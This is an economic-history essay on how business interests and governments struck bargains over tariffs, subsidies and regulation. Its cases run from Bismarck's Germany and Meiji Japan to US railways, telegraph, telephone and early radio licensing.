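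Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz's first navy law, in 1898, provided for a fleet of 19 battleships, and a second, in 1900, raised the number to 38. Because the laws fixed the size of the fleet years ahead, later parliaments could not easily refuse the money, and heavy-industry firms such as Krupp, which made armour plate, could now count on orders. Industrialists in turn helped to finance the Navy League, which campaigned for the fleet.

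The historian Eckart Kehr argued in 1930 that this was a second trade, in which landowners accepted a navy they disliked and industrialists accepted higher grain duties, which the Reichstag voted in 1902. Geoff Eley challenged him in a 1974 article, arguing that the attempt to unite industry and agriculture behind tariffs had little to do with the navy. The naval laws also depended on the votes of the Centre Party, which belonged to neither side of Kehr's bargain. By 1902 the supposed partners were quarrelling. Torp cites an article from that year in the Agrarian League's daily that discussed lowering the industrial duties, and another in a Berlin paper that described an alliance between the free traders and the farmers' lobby. The bargain may have survived because each partner could threaten the other's tariff.

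### Predicting the coalition from land, labour and capital

Rogowski (1987), in *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Trade*, tried to predict such alliances from what a country has in abundance. He started from a result in trade theory, the Stolper–Samuelson theorem. Suppose a unit of cloth takes two units of labour and one of land, a unit of grain takes one of labour and two of land, and competition keeps each price equal to its cost. With w for the wage and r for rent,

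2w + r = price of cloth, and

w + 2r = price of grain.

If both goods sell for 30, the wage and the rent are both 10. If imports then push the price of grain down to 27, solving the two equations again gives a wage of 11 and a rent of 8. The price of grain has fallen by 10 per cent but rent has fallen by 20 per cent, so landowners can buy less of everything, even grain. Workers can buy more of both goods.

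When trade becomes easier, owners of the factors of production that are abundant at home generally gain, and owners of scarce ones lose. *International trade and domestic politics* (Midford 1993) restates the political prediction that owners of abundant factors unite for free trade and owners of scarce ones for protection. With three factors, the predicted alliances differ between countries.

| Country, late nineteenth century | For free trade | For protection |
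|---|---|---|
| Britain (little land) | Capital and labour | Landowners |
| United States (plenty of land) | Farmers | Capital and labour |
| Germany (plenty of labour) | Labour | Landowners and capital |

The last row is the marriage of iron and rye, which the workers opposed. The prediction is impressive for such a simple model, but it depends on classing Germany as short of capital. That is reasonable for 1879 but doubtful by 1900, when German firms were competing well even in the British and American markets. If Germany was no longer short of capital, the model would predict industrialists drifting towards free trade, which fits their support for Caprivi's treaties.

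Class explains the divisions within industry less well. Steelmakers and toolmakers both owned capital, yet they took opposite sides on iron duties. Hiscox (2002), in *Commerce, Coalitions, and Factor Mobility*, explains that broad class alliances should appear only if land, labour and capital can move easily between industries. A blast furnace can only make iron, so in the short run its owner shares the iron industry's interests.

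Votes in parliament offer a more direct test. Schonhardt-Bailey (1998) compiled four important Reichstag votes between 1879 and 1902 in *19th Century Germany Data*, and used them in *Parties and interests in the 'marriage of iron and rye'* (1998) to compare three explanations of the alliance. She assumed that a district's economy could affect its member's vote both directly and through the party it elected. Of the three, only Rogowski's model helped explain how the alliance changed over time, though some votes contradicted it in the short run. She also found that the influence of party and of local interests varied from vote to vote, so she thought it more useful to ask why than to separate their effects, as she later tried to do for Peel's Conservatives.

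In *The Peculiarities of German History* (1984), David Blackbourn and Geoff Eley argued that industrialists got much of what they wanted from the empire, including secure property and a national market, and that farmers and nationalists organised themselves and often pushed governments further than they wished to go. They were responding to the many historians who had described an old elite manipulating a timid middle class and a gullible peasantry. Lehmann-Hasemeyer's finding that voters switched is consistent with their argument, though it cannot show whether those voters moved on their own or followed a landlord's lead. The Junkers did have advantages, such as a Prussian voting system that favoured property. But Gourevitch also lists France, a parliamentary republic, among the countries with high duties on both industrial and farm goods, so a bargain like this one did not require a leader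 like Bismarck.

### Mitsubishi and the Japanese government

In 1868 young samurai overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and took power in the name of Emperor Meiji. American warships had forced the country open in the 1850s, and the new rulers feared foreign domination so much that the political replacement effect did not hold them back. They abolished the feudal ranks, including their own, and introduced conscription and compulsory schooling. Treaties with the Western powers kept Japanese duties low, so the government could not copy Bismarck's tariff and paid subsidies instead.

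The best-known recipient of state support was Mitsubishi, the shipping company of Yataro Iwasaki, a former samurai. *Business Groups and the Big Push* (Morck and Nakamura, 2007) reports that from 1875 the company received ¥250,000 a year for carrying the mail. The state's Nagasaki shipyard also repaired its ships, probably below cost. In return, Mitsubishi had to keep modern accounts, and it gave Japan a merchant fleet that could compete with foreign lines and carry troops, as it did during the Satsuma samurai rebellion of 1877. The company soon carried most of the country's foreign trade.

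Mitsubishi lost its political protectors when an assassin killed Toshimichi Okubo in 1878 and Shigenobu Okuma fell from office in 1881. Rival politicians accused the company of overcharging and of spending its subsidies on other businesses. In 1882 the government told it to stick to shipping or lose its subsidies. Mitsui, an old merchant house, then helped set up a competitor, Kyodo Unyu, which was led by military men and received generous subsidies. Mitsubishi's shipping revenue fell from ¥4.6 million in 1881 to ¥2.3 million in 1883.

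With a rival to Mitsubishi, the state had a better outside option and briefly got a much better bargain. But competition was ruining both companies, and in 1885 they merged into Nippon Yusen Kaisha (NYK). The state again had one large shipping partner, and Mitsubishi was free to expand into mining and shipbuilding.

### The state's factories and their sale

In most other modern industries the government had nobody to subsidise. Mitsui and Sumitomo, another old house, were wary of businesses they did not understand, and a bank that several families founded together broke down because they quarrelled. The government therefore built its own railways, mines, shipyards and textile mills. Some of the mills were pilot factories to show private owners how the machinery worked. Morck and Nakamura put the cost of subsidies and their administration between 1868 and 1885 at about ¥128 million, although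 the components they list do not quite add up to that. For comparison, Japan's national income in 1878 was ¥397 million.

Most of these enterprises lost money. Morck and Nakamura (2018) write that there was little overt corruption, but that managers lobbied for more funds and had no reason to economise. The rebellion of 1877 then cost ¥41.6 million, about 70 per cent of the previous year's budget. The government printed money to help pay for it, and prices soared. Masayoshi Matsukata, finance minister from 1881, cut subsidies and began to sell the enterprises. By 1896 the state had disposed of 26 large ones. The table shows six of the sales, with prices from Morck and Nakamura.

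| Enterprise | Buyer | Book value (¥) | Estimated value (¥) | Price (¥) | Price as share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ani copper mine | Furukawa, 1885 | 1,673,211 | 240,772 | 337,766 | 140% |
| Nagasaki shipyard | Mitsubishi, 1887 | 1,130,949 | 459,000 | 459,000 | 100% |
| Hyogo shipyard | Kawasaki, 1887 | 816,139 | 320,196 | 188,029 | 59% |
| Kamaishi ironworks | Tanaka, 1887 | 2,376,625 | 733,122 | 12,600 | 2% |
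| Miike coal mine | Sasaki, 1888 (Mitsui from 1889) | 757,060 | 448,549 | 4,590,439 | 1,023% |
| Tomioka silk mill | Mitsui, 1893 | 310,000 | 105,000 | 121,460 | 116% |

### Favours or sound policy?

Historians such as E. Herbert Norman, writing in 1940, thought the state had sold its factories to well-connected merchants for very little. Contemporaries had similar suspicions. In 1881 newspapers revealed that the government planned to sell assets in Hokkaido on which it had spent about ¥14 million to associates of the official in charge for less than ¥400,000. The government cancelled the sale after the outcry.

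Morck and Nakamura defend the programme, arguing that book values recorded what the state had spent, often wastefully, rather than what the businesses could earn. Kamaishi sold for almost nothing, but it had failed so badly that the government had already closed it. The state auctioned its profitable mines, and Mitsui narrowly outbid Mitsubishi for Miike. The sales also ended years of losses, and some buyers did far better than the officials had. Mitsubishi rebuilt the Nagasaki shipyard with trained engineers, and by 1895 it was the leading yard in Japan. Morck and Nakamura cite a historian who suspected that the government had forced the loss-making yard on Mitsubishi to weaken the company.

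The estimated values in the table support this defence for the mines, but less strongly for the shipyards. The Nagasaki yard sold for exactly its estimated value, which suggests that nobody bid the price up, and the government gave Mitsubishi fifty years to pay without interest. Fifty yearly instalments of ¥9,180 add up to ¥459,000, but at an interest rate of 10 per cent they were worth only about ¥91,000 at the time of the sale. Mitsubishi settled the debt at once for roughly that sum, or 8 per cent of the yard's book value.

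Later success does not prove that a price was fair, and the famous buyers are a biased sample. The Monbetsu sugar works, which had a book value of ¥258,492, sold for ¥994 in 1890 and closed six years later. Sumitomo's manager distrusted the government and never bid, so there were fewer bidders. The Takashima coal mine shows how hard it is to tell a favour from an ordinary purchase. The state sold it in 1874 to the politician Shojiro Goto, who could barely pay his debts. Iwasaki took it over in 1881 for about ¥860,000, most of which went to Goto's creditors. He had calculated that the mine was hardly worth the price, so Morck and Nakamura suspect that he was buying political goodwill. The mine went on producing coal until 1986.

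On this evidence, selling was sound policy, but some of the individual sales were favours. *Pioneering Privatization*, a conference paper on the Meiji sales, notes that hardly anyone has systematically studied the government's ideological and political motives for selling at all.

### A bargain between interests, and a state that made its partners

Bismarck dealt with two groups that already had money, votes and organisations. Each could have joined a different coalition, so he had to keep offering both of them something. The Japanese government at first had a stronger position. Mitsubishi could hardly have survived without its subsidies, so ministers could order the company about in 1882. Once Iwasaki's family owned profitable mines and a shipyard, it could refuse a bad offer. The state had weakened its own bargaining position by helping to create a capable partner. Mitsui fits this account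 less well because it was already rich under the shoguns, but it too gained new industries from the government's sales of state enterprises.

The large family-controlled groups that resulted are known as zaibatsu. They used income from mines to start new businesses, and later raised money from the public without giving up control. A holding company that owns 51 per cent of one firm, which owns 51 per cent of a second, controls the second while supplying 26 per cent of its capital. Adding a third firm to the chain lowers the figure to 13 per cent. Morck and Nakamura argue that the zaibatsu coordinated Japan's industries better than the state had, though they call their reasoning speculative.

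Similar groups were excluded in both countries, though by different means. German workers paid more for bread because of the alliance's grain tariffs. Japanese farmers paid the land tax that funded most of the early Meiji budget, and many lost their land when Matsukata's policies lowered crop prices. Few farmers could vote for the parliament that Japan established in 1890.

Morck and Nakamura believe that the failure of the state's factories kept government and business apart until the 1930s and left firms with little to gain from political influence. Direct subsidies did stay small, but the navy was a lucrative customer. In 1914 prosecutors discovered that officials of Mitsui's trading company had bribed naval officers to secure a battlecruiser contract for the British shipbuilder Vickers, and the scandal brought down the cabinet.

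## Railways, telegraph and telephone in the United States, 1850–1914

In the 1850s the American government raised little in taxes and, unlike Japan's later government, had no state factories to sell, but it owned an enormous amount of land. In 1850 Congress gave Illinois public land to help finance the Illinois Central Railroad, and it soon made similar grants elsewhere. The Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860 let the builders of a line to the west coast run their wires across public land and use up to 160 acres at each repair station, free of charge.

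A railway to the Pacific would cost far more than a telegraph line. By 1862 the Civil War had made Congress anxious to tie California to the Union, and the southern members who wanted a southern route had left.

### Paying for track by the mile

The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 created the Union Pacific Railroad Company to build a railroad and telegraph line west, and authorised the Central Pacific of California to build east to meet it. Each company received ten square miles of land for each mile of track, in alternate squares on either side of the line. The government kept the squares in between, which it hoped to sell for more once trains were running.

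The government also lent the companies its own thirty-year bonds, which paid 6 per cent interest and could be sold for cash. The amount per mile depended on the terrain. Three commissioners had to inspect forty finished miles before the Treasury released any bonds. In return the companies had to carry mail, troops and supplies whenever the government asked, at rates no higher than private customers paid. They also had to use American iron, and would forfeit the line if they did not complete it by July 1876. Congress could reduce fares if annual profits exceeded 10 per cent of the railway's cost.

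Few investors accepted these terms, so Congress improved them in an amending act in 1864. The act doubled the land grant to 12,800 acres a mile, let the companies keep coal and iron land, and released government bonds after twenty miles of track. It also allowed each company to issue its own bonds, up to the value of the government's, and required that private bondholders be repaid before the government if the company failed.

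| Terrain | Government bonds per mile | Company's own bonds per mile, from 1864 | Total borrowing per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plains and California lowlands | $16,000 | $16,000 | $32,000 |
| Between the mountain ranges | $32,000 | $32,000 | $64,000 |
| Rocky Mountains and Sierra Nevada | $48,000 | $48,000 | $96,000 |

These rates gave the companies a reason to argue over where the mountains began. The law left that decision to the president, and Abraham Lincoln placed the western base of the Sierra Nevada about seven miles from Sacramento, on almost flat ground. Each mile reclassified as mountainous brought the Central Pacific another $32,000 in government bonds.

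The two lines met in Utah in May 1869, seven years ahead of the deadline. The government eventually recovered most of the principal and interest on its loans. The railway also harmed the Native American nations that lived along the route. The 1862 Act committed the government to extinguish their land titles as quickly as possible, and they had no part in the agreement.

### Crédit Mobilier

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Credit Mobilier Investigation* (1873) describes how the Union Pacific's leading shareholders profited from building the line whether or not it later made money. In 1864 they gained control of a Pennsylvania company, Crédit Mobilier of America. As managers of the railway, they hired Crédit Mobilier to build it at a price they set themselves. To pay, the railway borrowed as much as the law allowed. Crédit Mobilier's shareholders divided what was left after construction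 costs, while the railway still owed the debt.

The early contracts earned little. In August 1867 Oakes Ames, a wealthy Republican congressman from Massachusetts, agreed to build 667 miles for $42,000 to $96,000 a mile, a total of $47 million. He passed the contract to seven trustees, who were to distribute the profits among Crédit Mobilier's shareholders. The top price equalled the most the railway could borrow for a mile of mountain track. The committee considered any excessive profits a fraud on the government, because Congress had let private bonds rank ahead of the government's only to get the railway built.

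Ames's supporters argued that the law made the Union Pacific sell its shares for more than investors would pay, so it needed a construction company to raise capital and limit investors' liability (Mitchell 2026, *The Ultimate Congressional Scandal*). The committee agreed that most capitalists had thought the project too risky. That risk justifies a high price for construction, but it does not explain why the same people had to agree the price on behalf of both companies.

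American Heritage's *It Was Bad Last Time Too* puts their profit at $33 million to $50 million, and History.com's *Crédit Mobilier* puts it at more than $44 million. The estimate depends heavily on how one values the Union Pacific shares in which Crédit Mobilier paid some of its dividends. In late 1867 Thomas Durant, the enterprise's leading figure, valued $5,000 of Union Pacific bonds and $20,000 of its shares at about $9,000 together, so he must have thought the shares were worth about a fifth of their face value.

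That December Ames began offering Crédit Mobilier shares to other members of Congress at their face value of $100 plus interest, although insiders thought they were worth at least double. He sold 160 of them to nine representatives and two senators, according to EBSCO's *Oakes Ames*. Some buyers put up no money. Ames let William Kelley of Pennsylvania take ten shares and pay the $1,047 he owed, including interest, later. Within six months Ames had collected $776 from selling the bonds that the shares paid as a dividend, and another $600 in cash. He deducted the price and sent Kelley a cheque for the remaining $329. The committee found that the future president James Garfield received the same sum in the same way, though Garfield maintained that it was a loan.

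Ames told the members of Congress who bought the shares that the Union Pacific already had all the laws it wanted, and the House committee accepted that he believed this. He wanted to keep those laws. In the same month, a Wisconsin congressman introduced a bill to regulate the railway's rates. The company had already sunk its money into track, so Congress could impose worse terms and the company could not easily withdraw, a problem known as the obsolescing bargain. Ames therefore wanted members to have a personal stake in the original terms, and wrote that he would place the shares "where it will do most good to us". Most of the buyers already supported the railway. The committee found no sign that the shares had changed their official conduct, and concluded that they had been careless rather than corrupt.

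It judged James Brooks, a New York Democrat, more harshly. The government had appointed him as a director of the Union Pacific to help protect its interests, and the law barred such directors from owning the railway's shares. He put 150 Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name.

The New York Sun exposed the affair in September 1872. The House censured Ames and Brooks but did not expel them. In 1874 the Democrats gained almost 100 seats and took control of the House. Mitchell thinks the scandal contributed, along with a financial panic and a pay rise that Congress had voted itself.

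### Western Union and the election of 1876

By 1866 Western Union had absorbed its main telegraph rivals. It carried the reports of the Associated Press (AP), the cooperative that supplied many American newspapers with news from elsewhere. Western Union gave the AP favourable rates, and in return the AP kept its business with Western Union. New telegraph companies therefore struggled to win the AP, the largest customer, and new press agencies could not match the AP's costs.

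Western Union's main political worry was nationalisation. An 1866 law let telegraph companies build along post roads but gave the government the right to buy their lines after five years. ETHW's encyclopedia article *Western Union* describes the attempt to put the telegraph under the Post Office as one of the two major challenges to the company's monopoly before 1910. Western Union gave many officeholders free telegraph service, and so a personal reason to leave the telegraph in private hands.

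Western Union's ties to the Republicans went back to the Civil War. In a book extract reposted by Dialogic (2013), the legal scholar Tim Wu writes that the Union Army had built many of the lines that Western Union later owned. He also writes that the company and the AP wanted the Republican Rutherford B. Hayes to win the 1876 presidential election, partly because Hayes was a close friend of William Henry Smith, a former politician who had become an important figure at the AP.

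The Democrat, Samuel Tilden, won the popular vote but was one short of the 185 electoral votes he needed. Both parties claimed the other twenty, which came from Florida, Louisiana, South Carolina and one elector in Oregon. A special commission voted eight to seven, along party lines, to give all twenty to Hayes.

Parts of the telegraph's role are well documented. John Reid, an editor at the New York Times, urged the Republican chairman to telegraph party leaders in the disputed states and tell them not to concede. Reid then took the telegrams to a Western Union office and charged them to his newspaper, according to The Reconstruction Era's *Counting the Vote in 1876*. Western Union kept copies of the messages it handled, and some reached the press a few years later. They showed that the Democrats had tried to bribe the state boards that certified the votes, according to an American Heritage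 article on the election. Hayes also rewarded Smith by appointing him collector of customs at Chicago.

The evidence that Western Union itself worked for Hayes is weaker. History News Network states that the company leaked a telegram to the New York Times to prevent Hayes from conceding. The company had a motive and the opportunity, but so did any sympathetic clerk with access to the files. The later publication of Democratic telegrams does not prove the company's involvement either, because congressional committees had obtained its files by subpoena in 1877 and may have been the source of the leak.

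Even a deliberate leak probably did not decide the election, because Republicans controlled the boards in the three southern states and had a majority on the commission. Black southerners lost most from the settlement that followed. Hayes withdrew the troops protecting the last Republican state governments in the South, and white Democrats gradually stripped Black citizens of the vote.

Organised workers also remained outside the alliance between Republicans and large companies. In July 1877 Hayes sent federal troops against railway workers striking over wage cuts. California State University's *The Corporate Class in American Politics* cites a count of at least 671 deaths from state and company action against workers between 1877 and 1947.

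### The states regulate, and a court stops them

Railway customers had meanwhile turned to their state legislatures. Farmers in the Midwest often had only one railway within reach, and many joined the Grange, a farmers' association founded in 1867. Small-town merchants complained just as much about railway rates. Gordon notes in *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)* that railways had until then operated almost without regulation, despite their land grants and subsidies. In the 1870s several Midwestern states set maximum rates.

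Businesses challenged these laws in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Illinois had capped what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge for storage, and the firm of Munn and Scott argued that the cap took its property without due process of law. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, seven to two. It reasoned that the warehouses stood between western farmers and their markets, so the public had an interest in their use and the state could regulate their prices. The Court upheld state railway rates on the same day.

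The railways regained some freedom from state regulation in 1886. The Wabash railway had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds for freight from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, but 25 cents from Gilman, which is 86 miles closer. Other railways competed for Peoria's business, while Gilman's shippers had little choice of railway. Illinois law forbade such pricing, but the Court ruled that only Congress could regulate journeys that crossed state borders.

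Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in February 1887. It required railways to charge reasonable rates and publish them. It outlawed pools, in which competing railways divided traffic or revenue to avoid price wars. It also banned railways from charging more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction when circumstances were similar. The Act created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first federal regulatory agency of its kind, to hear complaints.

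### Did the railways want to be regulated?

The Federal Lawyer (2015) gives the traditional explanation that Congress regulated the railways in response to public outrage over exorbitant rates. The historian Gabriel Kolko's *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) rejects this and argues that the railways were the most important supporters of federal regulation. Their pools kept failing because members secretly cut rates and no court would enforce the agreements. A federal agency could enforce them and would also protect the railways from hostile state legislatures.

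Some railway managers did think this way. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history, quotes a federal statistician who reported in 1879 that managers "quite generally" favoured a confederation of railways under government control. But the book traces the Act to a bill that a Pittsburgh congressman had introduced in 1876 for a group of independent oilmen. Congress also banned the pools that the managers had wanted it to enforce, which is a bigger difficulty for Kolko.

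The economist George Stigler turned the suspicion of regulators into a general theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as something politicians supply and industries demand. An industry may want a subsidy, a barrier against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or help in fixing prices. In return, it can offer politicians votes and campaign money. Customers usually outnumber firms, but each has little reason to resist. If a rule takes $1 a year from each of 10 million customers and divides the money among five firms, each firm gains $2 million and will hire lobbyists to keep the rule, while few customers will even learn that it exists. Stigler therefore expected regulation to usually benefit the regulated industry.

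Stigler's argument works best when the firms want the same thing and their customers are scattered. Neither condition held in 1887, because some railways had many captive customers and others had few, and the shippers disagreed among themselves. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) distinguishes short-haul shippers, who faced a monopoly, from long-haul shippers in places such as Chicago, where several railways competed. After 1887 short-haul rates fell and long-haul rates rose.

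Their model explains how the short-haul rule could have done both, and might even have made the railways more profitable. Suppose a railway carries 100 tons of local freight and 100 tons from Chicago, all at $7.50 a ton. Cutting its Chicago rate to $7 would win it another 10 tons and raise its Chicago revenue from $750 to $770. But under the new rule it would also have to cut its local rate to $7, losing $50 on local freight. Because every railway on the route faced a similar loss, each had less reason to start a price war, even without a pool.

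Gilligan and colleagues tested this by looking at how share prices reacted to the Act. Investors appear to have expected gains both for businesses that relied on short-haul freight and for some railways, especially those with many local customers and little state regulation. But some of the railways' gains disappeared when the ICC began to interpret the short-haul rule, which casts doubt on how much the rule was worth to them.

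### What the votes in Congress show

In *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (1989), Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast used House votes to examine which interests the Act served. The House and Senate had passed rival bills. The House bill, by John Reagan of Texas, banned pools, had a strict short-haul rule and left enforcement to the courts. The Senate bill, by Shelby Cullom of Illinois, relied on a commission and was gentler on the railways.

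The study began with what each group should have wanted:

| Group | Ban on pools | Short-haul rule | Commission instead of courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Against | Against | For |
| Short-haul shippers | For | For | Against |
| Long-haul shippers | For | Against | Against |

It then examined two House votes. In July 1886 members chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 134 to 104, and in January 1887 they passed a compromise between the two. The study estimated how much each member's vote depended on his party and on local conditions, including railway capital, the return on railway investment, the value of farmland, and whether his district was a rail centre or lay beyond Chicago.

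The three scholars concluded that a coalition of short-haul shippers and railways produced the Act at the expense of long-haul shippers. The short-haul shippers got their pricing rule and the ban on pools, and the railways got a commission. The scholars also argued that the outcome depended on how Congress worked, because committees could veto proposals and both chambers had to agree. The railways had more influence in the Senate than in the House, so the House could not impose Reagan's bill on its own.

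In *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, Poole and Rosenthal (1993) challenged this reading by analysing all the House votes on railway regulation between 1878 and 1887. They measured each member's general political position with NOMINATE, the method that Schonhardt-Bailey later applied to Peel's Conservatives. Once they accounted for that position, the local economic variables explained much less. Support for regulation was strongest in the South, which backed Reagan's bill by 57 votes to 4. Without those votes, it would have lost by 100 to 77. Southern members also tended to favour silver coinage and distrust large corporations, so railway rates were only one part of a wider conflict with the North.

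They also found a problem with comparing the two votes. The Supreme Court announced its Wabash decision between them, so members in January were choosing between different options from those in July. The original study had also classed California as part of the region beyond Chicago but left out Minnesota and Nebraska, which made its results look stronger.

This criticism weakens the claim that the votes reveal a precise bargain over short and long journeys. Economic interests may still have mattered, because Poole and Rosenthal accept that general political positions partly reflect them. A southern cotton farmer, for example, could have opposed the railways, the gold standard and northern banks for the same financial reason. The votes also count against a simple version of Kolko's argument, since the Act's most reliable supporters came from the region most hostile to the railways.

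The ICC's later history does not show steady capture either. The Supreme Court had made the short-haul rule largely ineffective by 1897. The Elkins Act of 1903, which the railways wanted, let the ICC punish large shippers who obtained unfair advantages. But the Hepburn Act of 1906 made the commission's rate decisions binding without a court order, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Commission*, and in 1911 the ICC refused the railways a general rate increase.

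### Standard Oil

The best-known recipient of secret railway discounts was Standard Oil, which John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded in 1870. It promised the railways large and regular shipments of oil, and in return they charged it less than its competitors. By about 1880 it controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining.

The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 outlawed monopolising trade. California State University cites evidence that its drafters meant it mainly to calm public opinion. It also says that the government used the act only against labour unions in its first decade, which is slightly overstated because the government also won antitrust cases against railway associations in the 1890s. The act became a more serious threat after 1901 under President Theodore Roosevelt.

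Standard Oil executives gave about $100,000 to Roosevelt's 1904 election campaign, but his administration sued the company in 1906. Campaign donations could not secure an enforceable promise, and by then attacking Standard Oil was popular. In May 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company to split into 34 firms. It also ruled that the Sherman Act prohibited only unreasonable restraints of trade, so size alone was not illegal. Rockefeller received shares in all the new companies and became richer as their prices rose. The break-up ended Standard Oil's unified control of the industry but left its owners their wealth. It also showed other dominant companies that a court could dismantle them.

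### AT&T accepts supervision

The telephone ended Western Union's dominance of long-distance communication, which Congress had not done. Western Union had entered the telephone business, but in 1879 it settled a patent dispute with the Bell company by leaving the telephone to Bell, while Bell stayed out of the telegraph. *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2011) describes this contract as a partition of the industry. In 1909 American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), by then the head of the Bell companies, bought control of Western Union and reunited the two businesses.

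AT&T's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and by 1907 independent companies operated about half of the country's telephones. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, responded by buying competitors and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913 the Justice Department sued AT&T over its acquisitions in the Pacific Northwest. The new postmaster general wanted the government to own the telephone network, as the British government had since its Post Office took over the main private company in 1912.

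On 19 December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, a vice-president of AT&T, wrote to the attorney general with an offer that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its shares in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independent companies use its long-distance lines if they met its technical standards and paid its charges. The government accepted and did not break up the company.

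AT&T kept its existing local networks, its equipment manufacturer Western Electric, and the only long-distance network that covered much of the country. It also kept its research and patents, which soon gave it a part in radio. It did not have to connect its customers with those of a rival in the same town, so businesses there often still had to pay for two telephones.

The threat of a break-up or a government purchase can explain why a company as strong as AT&T offered concessions. Suppose its network was worth 100 to its owners as it stood but only 40 after either event, and they saw a one in four chance that one of them would happen. Without a deal, they could expect 85. A settlement that cost them 10 and removed the threat would leave them with 90.

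Regulation could also protect AT&T's monopoly. Vail had publicly accepted regulation since 1907, as long as the regulators were independent and fair. He argued that a telephone was more useful when it could reach everyone, so a single regulated system would serve the public better than several competing ones. If politicians agreed, they would no longer have reason to treat monopoly as an abuse. State commissions that set AT&T's rates also had to allow it a reasonable return, and many could refuse to let a new company duplicate its lines.

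This seems to fit Stigler's theory, because AT&T gained protection against new entrants. But the public also gained from regulated rates and wider connections, and many independent companies welcomed the agreement because their customers could now make long-distance calls. The independents then had less reason to build their own national network, the one thing that might have seriously threatened AT&T.

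## Who got to run radio, 1919–1945

Two radio stations in the same town could not broadcast on the same frequency at the same time, whereas a second telephone company could run its wires along the same street as AT&T's, though this was wasteful. A receiver tuned to the shared frequency picks up both programmes. If the two transmitters' frequencies differ slightly, say by 1,000 cycles a second, it also produces a steady whistle at the pitch of the difference. The whistle can spoil reception much further away than anyone can follow the intruding programme, especially at night, when radio waves travel further.

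A frequency was therefore worth far more to a broadcaster who had exclusive use of it. He could not physically keep others off it, and private agreements with his neighbours did not bind newcomers, so he needed a court or government department that could shut intruders down. But the state did not also have to choose the broadcasters. Hazlett (1987), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, compares the idea that it did to believing that the government must own or license every house to keep intruders out of your backyard. Governments could have defined the frequencies and then auctioned them, or confirmed the rights of whoever had arrived first. The governments of the United States, Britain and Germany instead decided who could broadcast.

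### The Navy finds an American company

Before broadcasting began, radio carried messages to ships and across oceans, and Britain's Marconi was the leading company. The U.S. Navy took over most American stations during the First World War and then asked Congress to make its control permanent. Congress refused, so naval officers looked for a private American company. In 1919 they persuaded General Electric to stop negotiating the sale of its most powerful long-distance transmitter to Marconi. That October General Electric founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American subsidiary. The subsidiary could not easily refuse, because the Navy still held its main stations.

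RCA accepted conditions much like Cunard's in 1903. Its directors had to be American citizens, foreigners could hold at most a fifth of its shares, and a naval officer attended board meetings. In return, it gained the American end of the transatlantic business without having to face its strongest competitor.

The Navy also helped to end a patent dispute. Marconi owned the patent on an early vacuum tube, and AT&T the patent on an improved version. A court had ruled in 1916 that the improved tube infringed the earlier patent, so neither company could legally make it without the other's permission. During the war the Navy promised to cover manufacturers against patent claims. That protection ended with the war, and in January 1920 the Navy urged the companies to settle. General Electric, RCA and AT&T agreed to share their patents that summer, and Westinghouse, another electrical manufacturer,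 joined in 1921. General Electric and Westinghouse would make receivers for RCA to sell, and AT&T kept the rights to telephone-related radio equipment. Smaller manufacturers later had to pay RCA royalties or risk a lawsuit.

The partners had planned to use radio for sending messages, and they soon came into conflict over broadcasting. AT&T sold its New York station to RCA in 1926 and left broadcasting, and RCA founded the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), the first large network. The government had favoured the pool at the start, but sued it under the antitrust laws in 1930, after it had come to dominate its market. In 1932 General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their shares in RCA.

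### Seven months of interference

More than 500 American stations were on the air by 1923. Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, licensed them under a 1912 law written mainly for ships. A court ruled that year that he could not refuse a licence. Hoover had limited the Zenith company to two hours on Thursday nights, and in 1926 another court ruled that he could not fix a station's frequency or hours either. That July he announced that he would stop enforcing frequency assignments. According to McChesney's *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy* (1991), about 200 new stations went on the air and the total power of American broadcasting rose by 75 per cent. Few stations respected the frequencies that others were using.

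Congress responded with the Radio Act of February 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission. The commission could grant free, temporary licences if they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

The standard explanation is that Congress had to end the chaos. In 1943 the Supreme Court wrote that there were too few frequencies for everyone, so regulation was as vital to radio as traffic control was to the car. The economist Ronald Coase objected in 1959 that almost everything is scarce. There would also be chaos if one person tried to grow wheat on a piece of land while another parked cars on it, but property rights prevent this. He thought Congress could have sold frequencies as property too, but had never considered it.

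Congress had considered private rights and rejected them. In 1926 the owner of the Chicago Tribune's station sued a newcomer, and an Illinois court ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from the older station's frequency. Congress responded within weeks with a resolution denying that anyone could own a frequency. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, argues that politicians and established stations had struck a bargain. Under a first-come rule, newcomers could have claimed any empty frequency. Licensing let the commission keep them out, which raised the established stations' profits, and gave politicians influence over what those stations broadcast. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the Act, recalled that commercial broadcasters had first suggested the "public interest" test.

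Hazlett also suspects that Hoover deliberately allowed the chaos to make Congress act. A Hoover Institution review of Hazlett's book on the subject quotes Hoover's complaint that "the very success of the voluntary system" had made legislation harder to get. But Hazlett himself had blamed the court ruling for the interference in his 1987 paper, and the Justice Department had just advised Hoover that he lacked the power to prevent it. Hoover could have appealed the ruling but didn't. He may have welcomed the result without planning it.

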